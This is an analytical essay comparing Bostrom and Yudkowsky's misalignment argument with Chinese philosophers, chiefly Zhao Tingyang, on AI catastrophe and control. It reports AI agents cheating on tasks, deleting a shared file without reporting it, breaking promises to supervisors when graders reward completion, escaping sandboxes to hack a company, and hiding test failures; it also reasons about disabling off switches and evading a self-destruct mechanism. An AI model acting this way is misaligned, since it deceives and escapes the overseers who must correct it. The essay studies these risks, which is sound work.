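# How AI catastrophe is argued outside the Anglophone rationalist tradition

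## The argument from misaligned goals and the traditions outside it

There are several different arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe. The best known is that if people build a system far more capable than themselves, and it pursues a goal they did not intend, they may permanently lose control of the future to it. Philosophers in France, Germany, Italy, Russia, China, Africa and Latin America, along with Marxists and the Catholic Church, have described other routes to disaster, few of which depend on a machine with the wrong goal. They write about technology that sets its own ends, capital that nobody controls, people who lose their abilities or their nature to machines, and conquest by new means. Some of their ideas are older than the computer.

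The argument from misaligned goals developed in a small English-language community, called here the Anglophone rationalist tradition, which reasons in terms of goals, optimisation and probabilities. Its central figures are Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who long worked at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the whole field of AI safety back to these two men. Members of the community meet through venues such as the discussion site LessWrong and the effective altruism movement, which uses evidence and calculation to try to work out where money and effort do the most good.

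### Five steps from capability to loss of control

In outline the argument goes like this:

1. AI systems become very capable. They surpass people at planning, persuasion, science and the other skills that bring power.
2. Capability does not bring good goals with it. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Power, resources and survival are useful for most final goals, so agents with very different goals will seek the same means (instrumental convergence).
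4. Training does not reliably produce the goals that developers intend. A system may behave well in training for reasons that lead somewhere else afterwards.
5. A very capable system with an unintended goal would therefore have both a reason and the ability to take control from humans, and to keep it.

Goal misalignment is the usual term for an AI system pursuing something other than what its makers or users intend.

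Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality and convergence theses in *The Superintelligent Will*, building on Stephen Omohundro's earlier work on the "basic drives" of advanced AI. By intelligence Bostrom means only skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. This narrow definition lets him grant the objection that a truly rational being would grasp moral truths and act on them, since a machine might lack that richer kind of reason and still out-plan everyone. He admits some small exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

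The orthogonality thesis concerns only which minds are possible, not how likely engineers are to build a bad one. Bostrom argues only that a simple, alien goal is probably easier to build than a humane one. Any claim that misalignment is likely has to be based on facts about training.

An off switch illustrates instrumental convergence. Bostrom imagines one agent that calculates decimals of pi and another that counts the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Suppose, using arbitrary figures, that each has 1,000 days of work ahead, estimates a 50% chance of being permanently shut down tonight, and could disable the switch by giving up one day's work. An agent that leaves the switch alone can expect 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 days of work, while one that disables it can expect 999. Disabling the switch therefore gains each agent 499 expected days of work toward its own goal.

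The general case takes one line. With *T* days left, a shutdown probability *p*, a cost of *c* days and an output of *v* per day, disabling the switch pays if

(*T* − *c*)*v* > (1 − *p*)*Tv*, which simplifies to *pT* > *c*.

The output *v* has dropped out of the comparison, so what the agent produces doesn't affect the result. Neither agent needs to fear death to reach that result.

The result holds only if the agent has a goal that reaches into the future, knows about the switch, can disable it, and has nothing in its goal that counts against doing so. Bostrom notes that software can copy itself, so a particular running program may matter little to such an agent. It has reason to protect its goal instead. This is worse for developers than a simple wish to stay switched on, because they would try to change the system's goals if they found a fault.

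### What training has produced so far

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, make the starkest version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems more than they design them, and so cannot choose the goals a system ends up with. They conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt.

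The claim about training is the easiest to test by experiment. In one older example, researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right, where the coin usually was. In another, a program appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took the picture. Both programs' outputs looked correct until circumstances changed.

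Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for a more troubling version of the same mistake. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's work, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The model might learn to do the task or to do whatever the grader rewards, and as long as the grader rewards the right thing, nobody can tell which by watching. So the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then gave both copies coding tasks that forced a choice between finishing the work and keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor.

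They ran the test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points of a single training run. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader wanted the task done, and 9% if it had learned that the grader wanted honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the grader had grown during training. The late version's ordinary rate was close to 87%, which makes the 9% the more striking figure. This model was honest mostly when it expected honesty to be rewarded. However, the run included no safety training, and o3 is now an old model. The experiment supports the fourth step of the argument but is no evidence that the model had power as a goal.

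Results for released models are more mixed. Gray Swan, a security company, publishes the results of its own tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst result, at 62.8%. In one example of cheating from the same paper, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

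Asking a model about its conduct afterwards is of limited use. In hacking tests by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, models did not consistently admit attempts to cheat. They described these attempts as wrong less than half the time, perhaps in some cases because they had misunderstood the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%, with 475 runs for each model.

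The large gaps between developers suggest that a company can do a lot to reduce cheating. It is harder to tell whether this also changes the model's goals. One would hope for a cheating rate of 0.8% from a model that shares its developer's intentions, but one would also expect it from a model that aims to please graders and suspects it is being graded.

Evidence for instrumental convergence is thinner, but it includes a case from 2026. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026),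 a Ukrainian news report. The intrusion was a means to a separate goal, which fits Bostrom's pattern on a small scale, though the agents made no bid for lasting control.

### What counts as losing for good

The technical term for the catastrophe at the end of the argument is "existential risk", which Bostrom introduced in 2002, according to the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*. His later *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines it as a risk that threatens either to wipe out intelligent life from Earth prematurely or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

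The second half of that definition makes existential catastrophe a much wider idea than extinction. Bostrom lists four kinds. Humanity may die out early. It may survive but stagnate, never reaching what he calls technological maturity. It may reach maturity in an irreparably flawed form that realises only a small part of the possible value. Or it may reach maturity in a good form and be ruined later. One of his examples of a flawed outcome is a rich civilisation of machines that lack consciousness, with nobody left to enjoy the wealth. AI could therefore cause an existential catastrophe while everyone lives, by closing off every better future.

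People outside the tradition may dispute two parts of the definition. The first is "humanity", which means intelligent life that began on Earth, not the human species, so the replacement of humans by something else need not be a catastrophe. Bostrom adds that permanently ruling out any such transformation might itself be one. The second is technological maturity, which means economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable level. A society that chose to stay at a modest level of technology forever would therefore count as permanently stagnant, however contented its members were. Bostrom acknowledges that the concept of existential catastrophe is partly evaluative and that such a catastrophe is not bad by definition. Among philosophers closer to him, Greaves (2023) says in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that it is not completely clear what the concept means,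 and asks questions such as whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value.

### Four ways for the argument to fail

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, reduces the argument for AI catastrophe to two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject one of them. The paper describes four main ways to do so, which it calls survival stories. In a *technical plateau*, the science proves too hard. In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research. In *alignment*, powerful systems arrive but their goals do not lead them to destroy humanity. In *oversight*, some powerful systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them. Humanity survives if any one of these stories is true, so an argument for catastrophe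 has to rule out all four.

Believers in a technical plateau often doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, and think gains in separate skills may never add up to a mind that is superior overall. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI may not need to be superior, since millions of systems at roughly human level, in control of much of the economy and many weapons, could be dangerous through numbers alone. Because each developer profits from continuing to develop AI while everybody shares the risk, a ban would have to hold everywhere and, on the philosophers' time frame, for thousands of years. They think a serious accident might bring one about, but note that more than a million road deaths a year have not stopped cars from getting bigger.

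Humanity could survive through alignment even if an AI system cared only about pure mathematics. But such a system would still compete for scarce resources and might resist control. A laboratory whose systems ignored human affairs would also go on to build others that did not. Rory Svarc, one of several critics who wrote responses, objects that conflicting goals need not lead to destruction, since states have conflicting goals and mostly do not destroy one another. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that peace between states relies on deterrence, which relies on roughly equal strength.

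They concede more about instrumental convergence. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has shown that some of the standard arguments for it may fail in ordinary decision theory, at least for someone who knows nothing about an AI system's goals. They respond by assuming more about the system's situation. It has more reason to seek power if its owners keep replacing it, take what it produces and frustrate most of its goals. That seems right, but it makes the danger depend partly on how people treat the machines, which the off-switch calculation does not take into account.

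The three philosophers' argument against oversight is that every safeguard depends on something that can fail, such as a human supervisor, a shutdown switch or a piece of monitoring code. They add that small risks add up over thousands of years while the systems grow stronger. Leonard Dung proposes a fifth story, in which well-behaved AI systems keep the others in check, and the three philosophers are happy to include it.

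Their choice of what to count as destruction also matters for any comparison with other traditions. They include extinction, near-extinction and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices, but not political rule by AI over people who otherwise live much as they like. They leave open how destruction comes about, so the same premise can cover both a sudden attack and gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces them in many small, individually reasonable steps. Kate Vredenburgh doubts that slow harms fit so neatly, because no single step raises the risk by much, and a precautionary rule applied to one step at a time will never forbid any of them.

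### What "outside the tradition" means

The traditions differ in how they argue, and nationality is a poor guide to which one a writer belongs to. Two of the three people who wrote the survival stories work in Hong Kong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), from the French Center for AI Safety, gives an account of misalignment very close to Bostrom's, in which power-seeking systems behave well until they are strong enough not to. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory test leading models for dishonesty and self-replication in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026).

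Many critics write in English. The AI ethics community starts from harms that are happening now, such as biased decisions about work or credit, and traces them to unequal institutions instead of badly specified goals. It asks whose values a system is supposed to match. Its members seldom work with AI safety researchers. In a study of 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-author links joined people within the same community.

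The rationalist tradition has a cultural history too, though its members rarely present their argument as having one. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian of ideas Moynihan compares present talk of superintelligence with late medieval worries about an all-powerful God. Theologians distinguished what God does within the order he has chosen from everything he could do, and Moynihan sees a similar contrast between aligned and unaligned machines. He stresses that the resemblance does not make the risk unreal. Likewise, the origins of a Marxist or Catholic argument do not settle whether it is true.

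Many of the outside arguments belong to continental philosophy, the mainly German, French and Italian traditions of G. W. F. Hegel, Karl Marx, Martin Heidegger and their successors. English-speaking philosophers use the label to distinguish these traditions from analytic philosophy, which dominates British and American departments. An analytic philosopher will typically assess a claim about AI risk by writing out the premises and looking for the weakest, as Cappelen and colleagues do. A continental philosopher is more likely to ask what kind of society wants such machines, and how its idea of a human being must have changed for a machine to seem like a substitute. Such arguments can expose assumptions that a list of premises takes for granted, but they are harder to test because they rarely include a mechanism, a date or a probability. African, Indigenous, Latin American, Chinese and Catholic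 authors draw on still other sources, which the term "continental" does not cover.

The framings differ on what acts, what is lost, who is harmed and what would help. In the misalignment argument, the actor is an AI system with a goal. Elsewhere it may be an economy, a way of seeing the world or a colonial power using AI as its latest instrument, and some accounts describe drift without any actor. Rationalists fear losing control, and with it the long future in Bostrom's definition of existential risk. Other authors worry about losing things such as skill, judgement, or a relation to other people and to the land, which could disappear even if everyone stayed alive and nominally in charge. Bostrom writes about harm to humanity as a whole, most of it not yet born, whereas a writer who starts from conquest will ask which peoples have already been harmed.

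The remedy depends on which danger one fears, and a remedy for one danger can worsen another. A perfectly obedient system would remove the danger of AI that disobeys. But if the fear is that people will forget how to work and think without machines, perfect obedience makes this more likely, because it removes the last practical reason not to hand everything over.

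## Machines that become subjects: Zhao Tingyang and other Chinese philosophers

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, shares Bostrom's central fear that people will build something more powerful than themselves and lose control of the future to it. Jeffrey Ding presented one of Zhao's essays to English readers in *The Bostrom of China?*, while he was a graduate student at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. But Zhao and Bostrom differ on what makes a machine dangerous. Bostrom's argument covers any capable system with the wrong goal, whether or not it has an inner life. Zhao thinks capability is harmless until a machine becomes a self, meaning that it can reflect on its own rules and replace them. He also thinks that teaching machines human values would make them more dangerous, and that people would lose something essential even under a superintelligence that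 treated them well.

### How humans came to want a successor

Zhao's argument starts in the Middle Ages, when scholars who wanted to understand God studied his creation, and so had to study humans, its most remarkable part. In the fourteenth century, Petrarch took this study further and made self-examination the centre of knowledge. This line of inquiry eventually led Descartes, Hobbes and Kant to displace God by describing the human being as an independent subject who lays down laws for the world.

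Zhao uses the term "self-defined human" for an independent subject that need not accept the form nature, God or history gave it, and he thinks this is now the ordinary modern idea of a person. In his account, people first remade themselves through education, then tried eugenics, and more recently redefined themselves through political rights, citing feminism, gay marriage and the transgender movement as examples. He also tells of a European man who wanted to change his birth year from 1949 to 1969 because he identified with people born then. Zhao doesn't mind whether the story is true, since he finds the man's logic hard to refute. He reasons that if everyone may choose their own idea of the human, everyone will choose the one with the greatest abilities, which leads almost inevitably to gene editing and AI.

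The list of examples is weak. A couple who want to marry are asking for a legal status that other couples already have, which is very different from designing a new kind of being. Profit and military rivalry would also push companies and states to build AI even if nobody held any philosophy of the self. But Zhao asks why anyone would want to build such a machine, a question mostly missing from the misalignment argument. In the creation story, God can safely make creatures with free will because he will always be infinitely stronger than they are. Humans are trying to make free creatures stronger than themselves, and Zhao regards this as careful reasoning in the service of an irrational goal.

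### The threshold of self-consciousness

Zhao (2019), in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, argues that the danger comes from a machine's self-consciousness, not its capacity. All machines outdo people at something, which is why people build them. A Go program that nobody can beat threatens no one, and a robot with many skills would just be a new source of labour. Zhao believes people can control any machine that lacks self-awareness, however powerful.

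Language matters to Zhao because a natural language can describe itself, as when people write English dictionaries and grammars in English. A machine that invented such a language for itself could describe its own programming. Zhou, in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a review of Zhao's 2022 book, explains that the machine could then reinterpret and rebuild all its program systems. Zhao calls such a machine a super Turing machine. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, follows the rules it has. A super Turing machine would have a will of its own and would change its programs and society's norms to suit its interests.

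He doesn't expect this to happen by accident. Many viruses, fish and mammals, he points out, have evolved almost perfect functions without turning into a higher kind of being. He argues that more computing power won't produce a self either, unless scientists deliberately put one in. But the comparison with biology counts against his argument, because evolution produced one self-conscious species without anyone installing the ability. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that developers grow AI systems more than they design them, nobody would have to install it in a machine either.

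An AI probably also does not need a self to cause serious harm. Bostrom's pi calculator has reason to disable its off switch without questioning its own rules, and the agents that hacked into Hugging Face were only looking for test answers.

Zhao could reply that even the pi calculator must represent itself, because it has to work out that the switch controls the system doing the calculating. If self-consciousness means no more than this, he and Bostrom nearly agree, and the threshold becomes a matter of degree, with present systems already partly across it. But Zhao has a stronger requirement in mind, a free will that makes its own laws, and he doesn't show that a machine without one is safe.

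Yu Hai, a sociologist at Fudan University in Shanghai, relied on the same premise in answering the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had predicted that inorganic beings would replace organic humans. In the newspaper Wenhui Bao (2017), Yu calls the prediction void unless the inorganic beings are conscious. He says a machine may learn what people like, but it has no heart and cannot grasp why they love *Hamlet* or *Dream of the Red Chamber*. He may be right, but a machine could take over a power grid without that understanding.

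In *人工智能的心智及其限度* ("The mind of artificial intelligence and its limits"), Qin Zizhong makes the more practical objection that Zhao defines self-consciousness in humans but shows neither how an AI system would acquire it nor how anyone could test for it. Qin proposes checking whether a system's values form a connected and transitive order, so that a system which ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. Zhao thinks animals rank their values more consistently than people do, so on his view a consistent ranking would be poor evidence of a self.

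The closest thing to a test in Zhao's own work is conversation. He suspects that Alan Turing chose it for his test because command of language is equivalent to a capacity for self-awareness. By that standard a good chatbot may already qualify as self-aware, and Zhao would have to accept this or find another mark of the self. A machine might also fail a test on purpose. Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, said in a round table that the same newspaper published as *人工智能* (2017) that AI systems with bad intentions might secretly agree to fail the Turing test so as not to alarm anyone.

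### Gödel's theorem and the reflecting machine

To support his claim that a computer cannot reach self-consciousness unaided, Zhao turns to the mathematician Kurt Gödel. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a machine could apply. Take any consistent formal system *F* that includes basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence *G* for which *F* proves

*G* ↔ ¬Prov(*G*),

which means that *G* is true exactly when *F* has no proof of *G*. Suppose *F* did prove *G*. *F* could then check that proof and confirm that it exists, but by the equivalence *F* would also prove that no such proof exists. A consistent system cannot do both. So *F* never proves *G*, and since that is just what *G* states, *G* is true.

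In Zhao's reading, a system producing theorems on its own will never produce a statement about itself, and Gödel had to impose self-reference on it from outside. He concludes by analogy that a Turing machine cannot reflect on itself.

The analogy fails because *G* is already a sentence in the language of *F*. Gödel translated statements about proofs into statements about numbers, and *F* can prove many of these. A program that lists the theorems of *F* will eventually print the equivalence above and the sentence "if *F* is consistent, then *G*", but it will never print *G* by itself. The theorem limits what a system can prove about itself, but it doesn't rule out self-reference. Programmers have long written programs that print or rewrite their own code. Gödel's theorem doesn't bear on whether a computer could be conscious.

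### Computing and thinking after the proofs of 2026

Zhao also argues that present AI computes without thinking. He expected AI to answer questions about Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis one day, but he would have counted this as computing, because humans had already done some of the thinking. He believed that paradoxes and questions about infinity would defeat a machine unless someone had given it the answers in advance. His example of a paradox was whether the sentence "this sentence is a lie" is true. For infinity, he wrote that a machine asked for the last digit of pi will calculate forever, whereas a person will see the problem and put it aside. He added that a machine cannot invent new rules and so cannot create.

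These examples are out of date. Ordinary chatbots reply that pi has no last digit. A proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Early in December, Anthropic posted a paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, which builds a counterexample. Two days later, six papers appeared in which an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes how the papers construct "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly.

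Nobody had given the machines these answers. Infinity was no obstacle either, since even a proof about infinite objects has finitely many steps. Zhao could still point out that humans posed the problems and that a formal proof follows fixed rules throughout. Both points are true, but the second is equally true of formal proofs by humans. He could also reserve the word "thinking" for founding a new branch of mathematics, but then "thinking" would just mean whatever machines have not done yet, and the distinction between computing and thinking could no longer support his assurance that humans are safe for now. The proofs do not undermine his main thesis, because they demonstrate capability, which he never feared.

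### Against teaching machines human values

Most alignment research tries to give AI systems goals that people would endorse. Zhao believes that AI would be most dangerous if it could learn human desires, emotions and values, which he sees as the source of all hostility. In his view, humans are the most dangerous creatures on Earth, and a machine that shared these traits would have the same reasons to fight.

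He sees three difficulties. Humans disagree about values, so a machine that learned one group's values would oppose everyone with different values. Machines with emotions and loyalties would probably add to human conflict. Finally, a free superintelligence would have no reason to keep an ethical code that benefits only humans, and would treat the code as a virus and delete it.

Zhao would therefore prefer a superintelligence without desires or values. He quotes "I have lost myself" from the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi*, and takes the lost self to be a person's preferences and prejudices. He also retells an episode from the novel *Journey to the West*, in which the gods lock the rampaging Monkey King under a mountain and still don't feel safe. The Monkey King stops being a threat only when he attains Buddhahood.

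Zhao's prediction that the machine would delete its ethical code conflicts with Bostrom's view that an agent has reason to protect its goal. Which of them is right depends on how developers build the machine. If they attach an ethical code to a system that wants something else, the code obstructs the system's goal and Zhao's prediction follows. If the code describes what the system wants, deleting it would be a loss by the system's own standard. Zhao might answer that a free subject is not bound by any of its goals and chooses among them, much as modern people did when they stopped taking orders from God. But the subject would still need some preference to choose by.

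The machine without desires has a similar problem. If it has no preferences, it has no reason to delete an ethical code or compete for energy, but also no reason to do anything useful. Once somebody gives it a lasting task, it has something that works like a preference, and the off-switch arithmetic applies even if it feels no greed or anger.

Other philosophers who draw on Chinese traditions do want to teach machines ethics. *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool* (Di Toro, 2026) discusses Liu Jeeloo's proposal to base machine ethics on Confucian ethics. Programmers would set up an environment in which a machine learns to act in ethically permissible ways. Confucian harmony doesn't require everyone to agree, so Liu thinks robots could keep the ethical diversity found among humans. This partly answers Zhao's worry about whose values to choose, though a preference for harmony is itself a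 value that some people reject.

Zhao's account of what makes someone human includes *ren*, or humaneness, which he takes from Confucius and explains as seeing other people as human. Strangely, he leaves *ren* out when he imagines what a machine would learn from people, and expects the machine to learn only the motives for conflict.

### Four safety conditions

If people build a superintelligence anyway, Zhao asks for at least four things:

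1. Humans and AI must not compete for energy and other resources. This would take a nearly infinite supply, perhaps from nuclear fusion or very efficient solar power.
2. Humans must keep technical control. Any attempt by the AI to change or delete its program should set off a self-destruct mechanism, and so should any attempt to remove the mechanism.
3. Designers must plan for extreme cases, because the AI may find a way around human programming or break down in a way nobody foresaw.
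4. Humans should prohibit all-powerful AI that can reflect on itself. Zhao considers only this completely safe.

He sometimes comes close to the idea of instrumental convergence, as in the demand for unlimited energy, because he expects a superintelligence to need what humans need. But abundance prevents conflict only if each side can have enough, and a machine with an endless task could use any amount of energy.

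Zhao calls his self-destruct mechanism the "Gödelian Program Detonator". He reasons that, since Gödel proved every system has gaps it cannot close, an engineer might hide the detonator in such a gap, where even a self-reflecting machine could not disarm it. He admits that the idea is a philosophical fancy and that scientists may not be able to build it. But Gödel's theorem is about proof, and a machine can delete a file without proving anything. It could also copy the rest of its code to another computer and leave the detonator behind. Even in logic, anyone can close a given gap by adding the unprovable sentence to the system as a new axiom, though the enlarged system will have an unprovable sentence of its own.

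A system that learns is changing itself all the time, so the detonator would also have to distinguish learning from tampering. Zhao doesn't explain how it would do this.

Yang Qingfeng (2025), in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("Reflections on the continuity theory of AI and an ontological analysis"), also expects the Gödel bomb to fail. Yang, a philosopher at Fudan, suggests that a superintelligence ordered to shut down might freeze in something like fear, copy itself elsewhere, or talk people out of the idea. He would prefer a machine that switches itself off willingly because it treats humanity as its highest purpose, as a person might make a sacrifice. But this would require giving the machine a very demanding value, and Zhao refuses to give machines values.

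Zhao describes, as an extreme case, a disaster that rarely appears in the misalignment literature. He imagines a superintelligence with something like a mental illness that is determined to destroy itself when humans can no longer live without it. Its loss might throw civilisation back to before the modern age. Such dependence also undermines his own detonator, which is a credible threat only as long as people can live without the machine.

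The remaining option is to ban self-reflection in AI. Zhao concludes that humans can control AI only if it stays flawed. Qin's complaint is serious here, because inspectors cannot enforce the ban if they have no way to recognise self-reflection.

### *Shengsheng* and the *Tianxia* system

Zhao bases the ban on *shengsheng*, a term from the ancient Chinese classic the *Book of Changes* that roughly means the flourishing and continuation of life. He distinguishes rationality aimed at truth, which in technology means working out what is feasible, from rationality aimed at survival, which sets a limit on the first kind. Under that limit, nobody may do anything that threatens the survival of the species, however feasible it is.

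Making things, in Chinese *zuo*, is supposed to serve that end. Zhao cites the old lists of great inventions, which include fishing nets, ploughs, markets, boats, calendars and coffins, and reads them all as ways to secure a future. He finds the same idea in the earliest written form of the word. The usual view is that the character shows the making of a shirt collar, but Zhao prefers to see a foot pressing down on a plough, since farmers make things grow. His principle doesn't depend much on this etymology. On his account, technology broadly helped to secure the future until 1945. Since then people have built things that could end the species, and the future has become a gamble.

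An expected-value argument weighs the chance of disaster against the size of the gain. *Shengsheng* forbids gambling with humanity whatever the gain, as does the German philosopher Hans Jonas. The rule is clear, but it doesn't help when every option carries some risk. A society that refuses advanced AI might die in a pandemic that AI could have stopped, and because the rule ignores probabilities, it offers no way to judge which choice is riskier.

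Zhao also objects to outcomes in which everybody lives. Even if the superintelligence were a kind protector, he argues, humans would have created their own ruler and lost their sovereignty, and they would live on in spiritual poverty. Cappelen and colleagues don't count such mild rule as destruction, but Zhao considers it a catastrophe, and successful alignment would not prevent it.

A principle about survival cannot explain why, since the species survives. Zhao's best explanation comes from his discussion of work and daily life. If a technical system met every need, people would stop needing one another and lose interest in each other, and with that they would lose most of what gives life meaning. This is plausible, but the system would not need a self to cause it. A set of very good, unconscious services would be enough. Zhao's own argument therefore implies that capability is not harmless,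 even without a self.

His remedy is political. He argues that modern institutions treat the individual as the unit of value, and that choices that are rational for each individual can be irrational for everyone together. Suppose, for example, that two states each decide whether to build a risky AI system. Using arbitrary payoffs, each gets 3 if neither builds and 2 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each state gets more by building whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 1), so both build and get 2 when they could have had 3.

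Zhao's answer is a world system called *Tianxia*, "all under heaven", with three principles. Every country belongs to a single political unit. Members put reducing mutual harm ahead of maximising their own gain. Any improvement for one must come with an improvement for all, which he calls Confucian improvement. If AI raised one person's income from 10 to 20 and left another's at 10, that would be a Pareto improvement, because someone gains and nobody loses, but not a Confucian one. According to Zhou, Zhao thinks only a *Tianxia* system can manage the world's technological risks.

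In the example, two states that put avoiding mutual harm first would both hold back. But a state that did so alone would get 1, so the principle is safe to follow only after everyone else has adopted it. Zhao describes a world where everyone has adopted it but says little about how to get there. He also fears that a small class will keep life extension and enhanced intelligence for itself and rule everyone else, and he thinks wars over these privileges might destroy humanity before any superintelligence does. Given that fear, he should see the danger in an authority with the power to permit or forbid technologies everywhere, because such a class would want to control it first.

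### Stopping early, evolving, or making a contract

Zhao is one of many participants in this debate. Song notes in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* that some Chinese philosophers are less alarmed about AI than Western ones. Hou Naizhen's *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* (2022), a Japanese-language survey of Chinese work on AI ethics from 2017 to 2021, covers whether AI is a subject as one of its main topics. Some researchers ask whether present systems are already subjects, and others ask what would happen if future systems were.

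Jiang Xiaoyuan worries mainly about mass unemployment, which would come before the danger that most worries Zhao. Zhao expects unemployment to pass, because past technological revolutions created new jobs to replace the old ones. Jiang noticed that AI experts make the same promise while also predicting that AI will eventually be able to do more than 90% of jobs, and he asked whether the new jobs are included in the 90%. At the Wenhui Bao round table he argued that mass unemployment would make society irreversibly unstable and might end with AI destroying humanity, though he did not explain how instability would lead to that. He compared AI developers to people who raise a tiger and reassure themselves that it is still small, and he said that society should stop some technologies at the source.

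The scientists in the discussion were not persuaded. Wei Hui, a computer scientist at Fudan, agreed that researchers understand the dangers poorly but said they would push ahead anyway, though he thought they might have to slow down once they began to simulate consciousness. The neuroscientist Lin Longnian expected governments to invest heavily in conscious robots. If China stopped, he said, Britain and the United States would carry on, and China would be as weak as it was a century ago. Jiang, the most pessimistic speaker, then gave way. He classed AI among the controversial technologies that a country now has no choice but to develop, and compared military AI to China's nuclear weapons programme. Zhao's world system is supposed to free countries from this pressure to race.

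A humanist might welcome the self-defined human that Zhao fears. Han Shuifa (2019), in *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the age of artificial intelligence"), accepts that a superintelligence might dominate, enslave or even exterminate people. But he finds popular pessimism contradictory, because pessimists expect machines to keep improving yet deny that humans must change. He argues that humans raise their own intelligence as they invent, and that from now on they should deliberately promote their own evolution. This is an alternative to a ban, but its weakness is speed, since software improves within months and changes to human biology usually take far longer.

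Yang accepts much of Zhao's picture but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He agrees that superintelligence would be a new subject and a deep threat to civilisation. Zhao speaks of an "upgrade of being" when an invention opens up a new way of life. Yang thinks superintelligence needs a stronger phrase, a "leap of being", modelled on Søren Kierkegaard's leap of faith. He writes that people can trust ordinary AI conditionally, but that with a superintelligence they may be left only with unconditional trust, like Abraham's trust in God. To anyone worried about misalignment, this abandons the search for a reason to trust the machine just when one is needed. Yang does offer two reasons: humans and machines are not by nature harmful to each other, and both develop better together. The first assumes what he needs to show. The second is true of many useful tools today, but it gives little reason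 to trust a machine that no longer needs people.

He is just as relaxed about development. In an interview with Xinmin Weekly (2025), he advised treating humanoid robots as potential others, aligning them firmly on basic values but not limiting their ability to evolve. Zhao's ban would stop that evolution.

Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun, in *从单智慧体社会到多智慧体社会* ("From a homo-intelligence society to a hetero-intelligence society"), are also hopeful. They argue that an AI system could in principle be conscious, on the functionalist view that a mind depends on how its parts work and not on what they are made of. They use evolutionary theory and game theory to argue that conscious machines and humans could live in harmony. Cappelen and colleagues' point about deterrence between states applies here too, since a superintelligence would by definition be stronger than humans.

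Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence"), try to turn the idea of living together into an engineering plan. They recognise the problem of unequal strength, since states form ordinary contracts under pressure and leave them when they become strong enough. They propose a different kind of contract with AI, aimed at a good life together. Software would watch for ethical friction between people and machines, suspend any disputed action, and refer the decision to human deliberation. An "ethicist AI" would help draw up the terms. The plan works only if the superintelligence accepts the suspension, so it requires either control over the superintelligence or its goodwill, and the original problem was how to secure one of these.

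Their most concrete case, which doesn't involve superintelligence, is that of a 36-year-old American who became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini in August 2025 and killed himself about two months later. His father has sued Google. Yang and colleagues read the case as a new kind of risk, in which the relationship between person and machine gradually reshapes what the person thinks and feels. They describe the machine as an algorithmic system without consciousness or responsibility, so if they are right about the case, a person can come to serious harm through a machine that has no self.

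## Technique that turns means into ends: Ellul and Severino

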